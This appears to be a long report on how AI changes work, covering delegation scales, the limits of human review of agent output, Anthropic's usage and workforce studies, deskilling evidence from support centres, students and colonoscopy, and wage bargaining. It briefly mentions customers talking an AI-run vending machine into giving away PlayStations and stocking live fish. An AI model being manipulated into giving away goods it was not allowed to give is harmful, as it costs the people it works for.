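Even when people keep making a judgment, they may not be the same people who make it now. Agrawal and colleagues discuss radiologists, who the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 were no longer worth training. Software might give a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, 33.3 percent of being malignant and 0.1 percent of not being real. Someone still has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer. That could be the radiologist, the doctor who treats the patient, or someone in a new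 job that combines radiology with pathology, so radiologists could lose their work even though a person would still make the decision.

### A scale of delegation

Companies usually have options between a tool that only advises and a machine that runs everything. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of human involvement, called the Human Agency Scale. The level falls as people hand over more to the AI. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to the bank.

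| Level | Human involvement | A fraud team at this level |
|---|---|---|
| H5 | AI can't function without continuous human involvement | An analyst investigates and uses AI to look things up |
| H4 | AI needs human input to complete the task | AI suggests what to do, and the analyst decides each case |
| H3 | AI and the person are equal partners and do better than either alone | AI finds suspicious patterns, the analyst calls customers, and the case rests on both |
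| H2 | AI needs minimal human input | AI decides, and the analyst handles the few cases it flags |
| H1 | AI handles the task entirely on its own | AI approves and blocks payments with no analyst |

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations what level of human involvement they wanted in 844 tasks they did on computers, and asked 52 AI experts what level the technology required. In 47 of the occupations, workers chose an equal partnership with AI more often than any other level. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on only 27 percent of tasks.

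Workers were positive about fully automating 46 percent of the tasks, usually because it would free time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about automating only 17 percent of tasks, and one respondent wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "no content creation." Hollywood writers similarly welcomed word processors but went on strike over AI. People choose what to keep doing partly by what they enjoy, so the tasks they keep won't always be the ones machines do badly.

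The survey asked workers how much collaboration a task would *need* for the worker and the AI to complete it effectively, though Shao and colleagues describe the answers as the level of involvement workers desired. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore come from different beliefs about what AI could do, and workers who had rarely used AI agents would have had little basis for judging that. The experts' ratings are also dated. They put only mathematicians and aerospace engineers mainly at H5, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found that AI progress had sped up in two areas, one of which was mathematics.

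A bigger difficulty is that a person can be heavily involved in a job and still have little say in it. The imaginary Aviation Maintenance Automator from the previous section can't turn a screw, so it needs a person all day. That would put the job at H5, even though the person only follows instructions. Licklider's operators, who did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, were in a similar position. The scale measures how much a machine needs people, so it has to be combined with a separate question about who can overrule whom.

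### When a person signs off

Many companies promise that a person will approve what AI produces. That approval is a real decision only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to find mistakes and can say no without being punished for the delay.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied its own staff and found that time was already short. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated how long it would take employees just to read everything their AI agents wrote in a week. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, using other software as they go. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results by department:

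- 12 hours in marketing and communications
- 26 hours in legal, policy and trust
- 43 hours in finance and accounting
- 424 hours in engineering and research

A week has 168 hours. An engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours could read about 9 percent of the output.

Managers don't read everything their staff write either. Engineers can run automatic tests, inspect a sample or have one agent check another. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people, which is some sign that the code is sound. But this counts only problems that somebody noticed, and if agents also do the checking, the person's signature adds little.

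Letting a review become a formality can make economic sense, because judging takes time. Agrawal and colleagues show that people will delegate some decisions even when a person would have improved them. If five minutes of an analyst's time costs the bank $5 and improves the average decision by $3, the bank is $2 better off skipping the review. A customer whom the software wrongly blocked might have preferred that the bank spend the $5.

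### Coding agents and two kinds of worker app

Programming shows how hard it is to separate a task from the judgments inside it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction.

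That looks like the division of labor Licklider hoped for, with people setting the goals. But some decisions about how to reach a goal matter as much as the goal itself. When someone asks an agent for a program to manage a clinic's appointments, the agent may choose how long to store patients' records and which employees can open them. If nobody at the clinic thinks to ask about these choices, the agent has made a judgment about privacy as part of writing the code. A count of planning and execution decisions doesn't show how many are of this kind.

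The choice of who decides is easier to see in apps that direct manual work. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast the Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, with Amazon Flex, whose drivers get work through an app and deliver packages in their own cars. The technology is similar, but it gives the cleaners more say over their work and the drivers less.

Imagine an app that records what an office cleaner has to do, where, and how long each task usually takes. One day it detects that a floor has stood empty all day. It could tell the cleaner, who then decides to skip that floor and spend longer on the kitchens. Or it could reorder the cleaner's list without explanation and report any departure from it to a supervisor. The prediction is equally good in both cases, but in the second the employer has used it to take away the one part of the job that called for discretion, without automating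 any of the cleaning.

A company can automate a judgment without automating the task around it. It can also automate the task and leave the judgment to people, as much current AI use seems to do.

### How much people delegate now

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, included a measure of how much Claude decided on its own. A program rated each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Translations, calculations and simple questions scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest.

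A translation scores low even when Claude writes every word of it, because the original text largely fixes the answer. The person has handed over a task that involves little choice. Someone who asks for a website in one sentence has also handed over hundreds of choices about what the site should contain and how it should look. (Literary translators would reasonably object that their work is full of choices too.)

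Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, an agent for office work. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same work, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post, for example, had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

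A gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations using the same model, Sonnet, so the difference is not fully explained by Claude Code users choosing the strongest models more often. The design of a product seems to influence how much people delegate to AI, and companies choose that design. This modestly supports the premise that the direction of AI is a choice, although people who want to delegate may also pick the product that makes it easy.

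Anthropic's reports call a session "automated" when a person gives Claude a task with little further input. "Delegated" is a better name, because a person who delegates a task may still have a job and may be doing more of it than before. In conversations about work from better-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about work from the lowest-paid third, and people took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like helping workers than displacing them. It could also mean that better-paid work is harder to delegate for now.

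The same report includes a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to their use of Claude from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. They are not a cross-section of workers. Around 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US employees. Managers made up 23 percent of the group, and women only 12 percent.

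More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Asked what AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned tasks that need judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about a particular situation. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The more experienced group may know more about the exceptions in their work, or have more reason to believe they are hard to replace.

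The people who delegated most were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their work, including their autonomy. Anthropic could not rule out that people who are already enthusiastic about AI delegate more. Still, the result suggests that people don't generally feel they are giving up control when they hand a task to AI. Over half of respondents hoped for a future of working with AI in jobs that felt meaningful, and just over half hoped it would take over drudgery.

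### An army of agents waiting for instructions

Anthropic's offices may be closer to full delegation than any other large workplace that researchers have studied in detail. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They combined usage logs with calendars, surveys, messages and hiring records. They also conducted 17 in-depth interviews with employees, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

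*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that human attention had become the bottleneck, with agents spending about 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, which Anthropic calls meta-work, rose from 10 to 22 percent. Even technical staff who managed nobody spent 16 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical knowledge, while junior hiring shrank.

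This is the best evidence so far that judgment becomes scarcer when AI makes everything else cheap. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about why complex systems fail, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent doesn't draw a salary as an idle employee does, so a long wait may cost very little. A better test would be how much more the company would earn if its staff could answer faster.

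Some work takes up attention without requiring judgment. One engineer complained that agents asked for help opening a juice box as urgently as if someone were bleeding. Sorting those requests is tiring, but people may not have to do it for long, because employees have already built an agent that sorts requests from other agents.

Anthropic's data also can't show how people use other companies' products, or what happens to people who use none. Usage logs end when the session does, so they don't show whether anyone checked the output, whether it was good or who had the authority to reject it. The workforce figures come from a company that sells the tool, tripled in size within a year and hires people who like using it. In an earlier study, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers were a privileged group with early access to the best tools and fairly stable jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI*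 (2026) covers other companies, with 66 interviews at 58 of them, but all 58 were Claude customers. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often required reorganizing roles around AI.

### Whether people and AI do better together

H3 on the Human Agency Scale assumes that a person and an AI working together outperform either one alone. The main evidence used to be discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall tended to appear when the pairs made decisions, and they did better at creating content.

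People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger to begin with, but not when the AI was. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. Unlike the people reading the reviews, the bird experts apparently knew when to ignore the AI.

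Adding a person to review software's decisions can make them worse. Suppose the software gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overrules it 10 times. In each of those cases, exactly one of them is right. If the reviewer is right in 3 of the 10, the review corrects 3 errors and introduces 7, leaving 86 correct decisions. If the reviewer is right in 6, the total rises to 92. A reviewer who is much less accurate than the software overall can still improve its decisions, but only by being right more than half the times they overrule it.

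Those experiments used AI that is now very old, and many asked people to accept or reject a single recommendation, whereas people now work with agents for hours. Newer studies have mostly measured whether AI speeds people up, which is a different question. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

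More recent tools have done better. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows that people working with a better model get results faster, but the speed-up compares only people working with models, so it doesn't show how much the people themselves added. Fable 5 might have done most of the work alone.

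Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. According to the Korean summary, they also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters wrote much more code. But the researchers acknowledge that the engineers chose when to adopt, so some of the difference may come from which engineers adopted early.

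Peter McCrory of Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human direction more valuable. AI also delivered its biggest productivity gains on complex work. These findings date from January, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Is AI acquiring judgment too?

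Acemoglu and colleagues' engineering case for AI that helps people assumes that AI is too unreliable to act alone. They attribute this unreliability to the fact that AI, unlike ordinary software, isn't bound by rules. In one of their examples, customers talked an AI running a vending machine into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish.

The opposing case rests on how quickly models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measure of time horizons in November. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

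The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the length of any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

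Results on real work are also less impressive. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the tasks agents can complete 80 percent of the time are 33 times as long when extrapolated from benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal results. He takes this as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. It is a good reason to distrust the exact dates, but OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23 percent in March.

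METR's most relevant results come from tasks that call for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, rate "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the best models a year ago were clearly below it.

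Judgment probably lags because of how companies train the models. They give a model millions of problems and reward it for right answers, which works well when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was worth choosing. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up mainly in the easily checked fields and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. For now this lag supports Acemoglu and colleagues, but the models are also improving at judgment, from a lower starting point.

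Companies also don't have to wait until AI is nearly flawless before they stop checking its work. If a check costs $50 and catches every mistake, and a mistake costs $1,000, a company saves money by skipping the check once AI gets fewer than 5 percent of these jobs wrong. If a mistake costs $10,000, the error rate has to be below 0.5 percent. An employer who puts a low cost on mistakes will delegate early, though the people harmed by them may put the cost higher. The same problem arose in the fraud example, but here the decision is whether to have a person in the process at all.

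### The right to decide

An AI model's ability to judge well doesn't settle whether it should make the decision. A surgeon usually knows much more than a patient about whether an operation would add years to the patient's life. The patient still decides, because it is their life and they may care more about the next six months than about the years after. If AI came to predict surgical results better than any surgeon, or even to predict what each patient would choose, patients would have a reason to ask its advice, but surgeons would still need to ask them before operating.

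The right to decide can mean little, though, if the person who holds it can no longer follow what is going on. An engineer who approves work that would take 424 hours to read has the authority to reject any of it, but can't use that authority on the 91 percent that nobody has time to read. People who want a real say will need summaries they can trust, fewer decisions or slower agents, all of which cost money. They will also need to keep enough skill to recognize a bad answer.

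Holding authority may be worth something apart from the income it brings, but it protects fewer people's livelihoods than a scarce skill does. A hospital has to employ enough experts to read every scan if humans must do the reading, but it could manage with one person if it only needs someone to take responsibility for the readings.

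## Whether using AI leaves people more capable

People who review AI's work need enough skill to recognize a bad answer, so it matters whether using AI builds that skill or wears it away. Both sides can find studies that seem to support them, partly because "more capable" can mean four different things:

- better results while using the tool
- a smaller gap between novices and experts
- skill that remains when the tool is gone
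- access to work that was closed before

In a hypothetical insurance office, a novice handles 10 claims a day and an expert handles 20. With an AI tool, the novice handles 18 and the expert 22, so the gap shrinks from 10 claims to 4. A year later the tool breaks down, and the novice handles 11, one more than at the start. A colleague who started on the same day and never had the tool now handles 15. The novice got better results all year with the tool but missed most of what a year of practice normally teaches.

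A gap can also shrink because the experts get worse. This seems to have happened in one of the largest experiments so far.

### Novices and experts in two support centers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from customers of a US software company. The company gave some of them an assistant built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and workers could ignore it. Its developers had trained it on past chats, marking which ones came from top performers.

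Workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent. The most skilled fifth didn't get faster, and they resolved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as others did after more than six months without it.

This is probably because the assistant passed on the methods of the top performers, who gained nothing from being told to do what they already did. The messages of less skilled workers also became more like those of skilled ones, which fits this explanation. Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so workers with and without it may have differed in other ways. But 22 workers the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot improved by a similar amount.

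*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomized test at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers who had it identified problems 8.2 percent faster, and customers rated them slightly higher, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. The assistant improved the conversations, but workers had no new solutions to offer because Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same.

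Ratings of the weakest fifth of workers rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while ratings of the strongest fifth fell by 0.28. The strongest workers' customers also came back a little more often. These workers probably weren't relying on the suggestions too much, since they used them least, in 18 percent of chats compared with 39 percent for the weakest fifth. Alibaba's chat workers handle several customers at once, and Ni and colleagues found that the strongest workers left each customer waiting longer when they used the assistant. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well.

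The exact sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. The effects average about 0.16 points when each fifth of the workers counts equally, but the effect for all workers together was only 0.04. This may be because the groups had very different numbers of rated chats. Workers who rank near the bottom after an unlucky month also tend to recover without help, which can look like an effect of the tool if the comparison doesn't fully account for it.

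### Advice that helped the stronger businesses

Support workers mostly decide whether to send a suggested reply. Running a business requires many more decisions, and AI widened the gap there. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues describe a randomized trial with small business owners in Kenya. The trial had 640 participants and ran from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Half could ask a GPT-4 business adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the other half got an online business guide.

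The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those in the stronger half may have done about 15 percent better. If a strong business used to earn twice as much as a weak one, with these effects it would now earn about 2.6 times as much.

Both groups asked similar questions and got a similar mix of generic tips and ideas specific to their business. The weaker owners more often followed the generic tips, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which often cost them more than it brought in. The stronger owners picked out suggestions that suited their businesses. One started renting gaming accessories to cybercafe customers, and another sold cold sodas to people waiting at a car wash.

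The trial supports the idea that judgment becomes more valuable when advice is easy to get. It also suggests that AI will narrow a gap when its suggestions are nearly ready to use, as in the support centers, because they can then substitute for experience. AI will probably widen a gap when people have to choose among many plausible suggestions, because those who already know their business choose better.

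All these studies used old tools. A current model could read the car wash's accounts, ask what its competitors charge and warn the owner against cutting prices. This might help weaker owners most. But AI agents also carry out plans, so an owner with a bad plan could now act on it much faster. METR's November pilot used far newer models, but it compared one model with another rather than novices with experts.

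### Do people get better at using AI?

AI could also widen gaps if using it well takes time to learn. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, partly because they brought different tasks. Among people doing the same narrow kind of task, the difference was about 3 points, and it was about 4 after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, country and type of use.

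These controls can't show whether the longer-term users learned anything, because people who get poor results tend to quit. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 60 percent of their conversations and the other half in 80 percent, for an average of 70. If half the weaker group quits and nobody improves, the average among those who remain is about 73 percent, a gap of 3 points without any learning. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and also that early users may have been more technical to begin with. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, so the measure may partly reflect how clearly people write.

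Selection could therefore explain the whole gap, though it probably doesn't. Longer-term users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction, as you'd expect from people who had learned where it makes mistakes. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to separate learning from selection.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did follow the same workers over time, and found that most of the improvement came in the first month with the assistant, with a slight gain in the second month and little change after that. People may need longer to master a general tool like Claude than one that suggests replies. But a 4-point lead after six months is modest, and newcomers may be able to catch up.

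### What students learned from practicing with AI

Skill at using AI is worth little when the AI isn't there. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how much high school students in Turkey had learned after practicing math with it. Nearly 1,000 students took part in the fall of 2023, in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practiced with only their textbook and notes. Others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third group had a version that used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Then everyone took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, compared here with those of the students who had no AI:

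| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 percent more | 17 percent lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127 percent more | About the same |

The ordinary chatbot clearly improved students' results while they had it and left them less skilled than practicing alone would have. Giving hints prevented most of this harm, which is good evidence that design matters. But students with the hint-giving chatbot learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems, so practice scores alone would have made the chatbot look much more effective than it was.

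The sessions covered only about 15 percent of the semester's math, so the experiment can't show what happens to students who use AI for years. But newer evidence is consistent with its findings. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on math students, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking they would have learned from.

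The support workers seem to have done better than the students. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during outages of the workers' AI assistant with chats from before they had it. During outages, workers who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before, but those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

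This result is less certain than the one from Turkey because breakdowns were rare and didn't happen at random, and the researchers could measure only how long the chats took, not whether they solved the problem. Still, following suggestions could plausibly teach a support worker and not a student. The worker sends the reply to a real customer, sees how the customer reacts and has to continue the conversation, while a student who copies an answer can go straight to the next problem.

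Design can make up for some of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which students learned more when they tried a math problem themselves before seeing an AI's answer. Training people to use AI can also help. In the education experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), training and structured guidance narrowed the spread in students' results without lowering the average.

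People's own impressions are a poor guide to how AI affects them. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The heavy delegators in Anthropic's June survey may be right to be optimistic, but the Turkish students could also see that they were getting more answers right with AI, and that didn't mean they were learning more.

### Doctors on days without AI

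For experts, the risk is losing a skill they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors usually measure the quality of these examinations by the detection rate, the share that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, averaging 28 years of experience, at four centers in Poland. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI in the three months after.

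These doctors still had access to AI. The centers switched it on for some days and off for others, and the study measured how doctors did on the days without it. They may have grown used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. That is a problem for patients who come on those days, but it doesn't mean the doctors forgot how to find an adenoma.

AI may not have caused the decline. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of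 experience could lose real skill in three months. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

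| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty makes a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

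That can't be the full explanation, because the third study found no decline among doctors who kept using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years. Those who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even in examinations without AI, while weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. The team included developers of the AI system, which calls for some caution, but it followed the doctors for much longer than three months.

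AI seems unlikely to destroy experienced doctors' skills quickly. It more likely changes their habits in some workplaces, but even that could distort measurements of how well AI works. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. If AI made doctors careless on days without it, their detection rate on those days might fall, for example, from 28 to 22 percent, while their rate with AI was 28 percent. A trial comparing the two kinds of day would then show a 6-point gain from AI, although patients would be no better off than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility. Zhou thinks it is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

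The Norwegian results for the less experienced doctors are also less reassuring than they look. These doctors did their last set of examinations well over a year after the first, on average, and some did fewer than 30 in that set. Beginners normally improve over such a period, but after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found almost no change in how often this group found polyps without AI. Like the novice who processed claims, these doctors may have kept the skills they had but missed some they would otherwise have learned. The study had no group of beginners who never used AI, so it can't show whether this happened.

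### Work that AI opens up

Lasting skill isn't always the right test of an AI tool. In 2025, Chen and colleagues described a Chinese chatbot that phones customers for couriers with hearing impairments. It didn't teach the couriers to make the calls themselves, but that isn't a flaw, because it removed an obstacle that had little to do with how well they delivered packages, much as glasses do for a driver with poor eyesight.

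The chatbot improved these couriers' position in a job they already had. Phone navigation did more to open up an occupation to new people, as London's taxi drivers found. The support assistant could do something similar for people whose English holds them back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it made workers' messages clearer and more like a native speaker's, with a larger improvement in the Philippines than in the United States. But everyone in the study already had the job, so the study doesn't show whether employers would hire people they used to reject.

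Access that depends on a tool ends when the tool is no longer available. A courier who moves to a platform without the chatbot may go back to getting bad reviews, which gives the current platform some power over that courier. Support workers who have learned to diagnose problems themselves can take that skill to another employer. Lasting skill matters most for people who have to catch the tool's mistakes, as doctors do, or who need the skill to learn later material, as math students do.

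### Who trains the beginners

Many experts learned their work by doing simple tasks that AI can now do. Checking hundreds of contracts for missing clauses is tedious, but it teaches a junior lawyer what contracts look like and how they go wrong. If AI checks the contracts, a law firm may still need senior lawyers in ten years but have no obvious way to train them.

Suppose a trainee costs a firm $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $50,000. The firm loses $10,000 a year on the trainee, or $30,000 over three years, and gets a skilled employee at the end. Now suppose AI can do the same routine work for $5,000 a year. The trainee's work is then worth only $5,000, so training costs the firm $55,000 a year. To keep the total at $30,000, the firm would have to train people in about six and a half months instead of three years.

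Before AI, the loss was small enough for a firm to accept. A loss of $55,000 a year gives it a strong reason to let other firms do the training and then hire the people they trained. If every firm does this, too few people get trained, even though all of the firms would like to employ them. This could happen even while AI improves the results of everyone who already has a job. Anthropic's own junior hiring has shrunk, although that alone doesn't show that training costs are the reason.

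The calculation assumes that trainees keep doing the same simple work, but AI could let them do harder work sooner. The support workers who needed two months instead of six are an encouraging example. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) gives another, in which doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But that study covered only six doctors, so the difference could easily be due to the doctors themselves rather than their training.

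AI tools may depend on people continuing to become experts. The support assistant learned from the chats of the company's best workers. Over time those workers followed its suggestions more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign that the assistant was getting worse, but they warn that if the best workers stop coming up with their own answers, later versions will have fewer new solutions to learn from.

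Employers could set aside time for people to practice without AI. That may not be enough, since the Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas. Practice probably works better when somebody checks the results and tells people what they missed. But the employer pays for the slower work and the checking, and the employee can take the skill to a competitor.

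## Whether productivity gains reach workers' pay and jobs

Employees who can take a skill to a competitor can usually bargain for a raise, because their employer has to pay enough to keep them. A tool that belongs to the employer gives workers less bargaining power than a skill they can take elsewhere, even if the tool makes them much more productive.

### Why producing more may not mean earning more

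Economists often treat pay as the result of a bargain. Workers won't accept less than they could get elsewhere, which economists call their outside option, and employers won't pay more than a worker brings in. Suppose *b* is the outside option, *v* is the value of what the worker produces, and *s* is the share of the difference that the worker can win. Then

pay = b + s × (v − b)

If an insurance claims handler brings in $400 a day, could earn $250 elsewhere and can win half of the $150 difference, the handler earns $325 a day. An AI tool then raises what the handler brings in to $440 a day.

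If only this insurer has the tool, the outside option stays at $250 and pay rises to $345, so the handler gets half of the extra $40. If other insurers also buy the tool and compete for handlers, the outside option might rise to $275 and pay to $357.50. But the tool may also let novices do the job, and then other insurers will pay less for experience. If the outside option drops to $210, the handler still earns $325, despite producing 10 percent more. A handler with no bargaining power (*s* = 0) earns only the outside option, however useful the tool is.

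Some workers take their gains as time instead of money. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article about Anthropic's interviews at client companies, describes an executive whose employees didn't want to say that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. They are better off, but a payroll database would show the same salary and hours as before.

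Extra work for colleagues cancels out other savings. The same article describes "Claude grenades", long AI-written instructions that heavy users send to their colleagues. If someone saves 30 minutes by having AI write a memo, and five colleagues each spend an extra ten minutes working out what it means, the company has lost 20 minutes. A survey of only the memo's author would record a saving of 30 minutes.

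Pay can also lag behind productivity gains. Many employers review salaries once a year, and a company may need several years to reorganize its work before a faster employee earns it more money.

### Two years of Danish pay records

Denmark is one of the best places to check whether chatbots have raised pay, because researchers there can link surveys about AI to official earnings records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared changes in earnings and hours between workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for the fact that adopters may have earned more from the start, but it can still mislead if their pay was already growing faster. According to an earlier version of the paper, the surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024 and covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations.

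Most employers in these occupations had started using chatbots in some way, and workers reported being more productive. But two years after the launch of ChatGPT, Humlum and Vestergaard detected no change in earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

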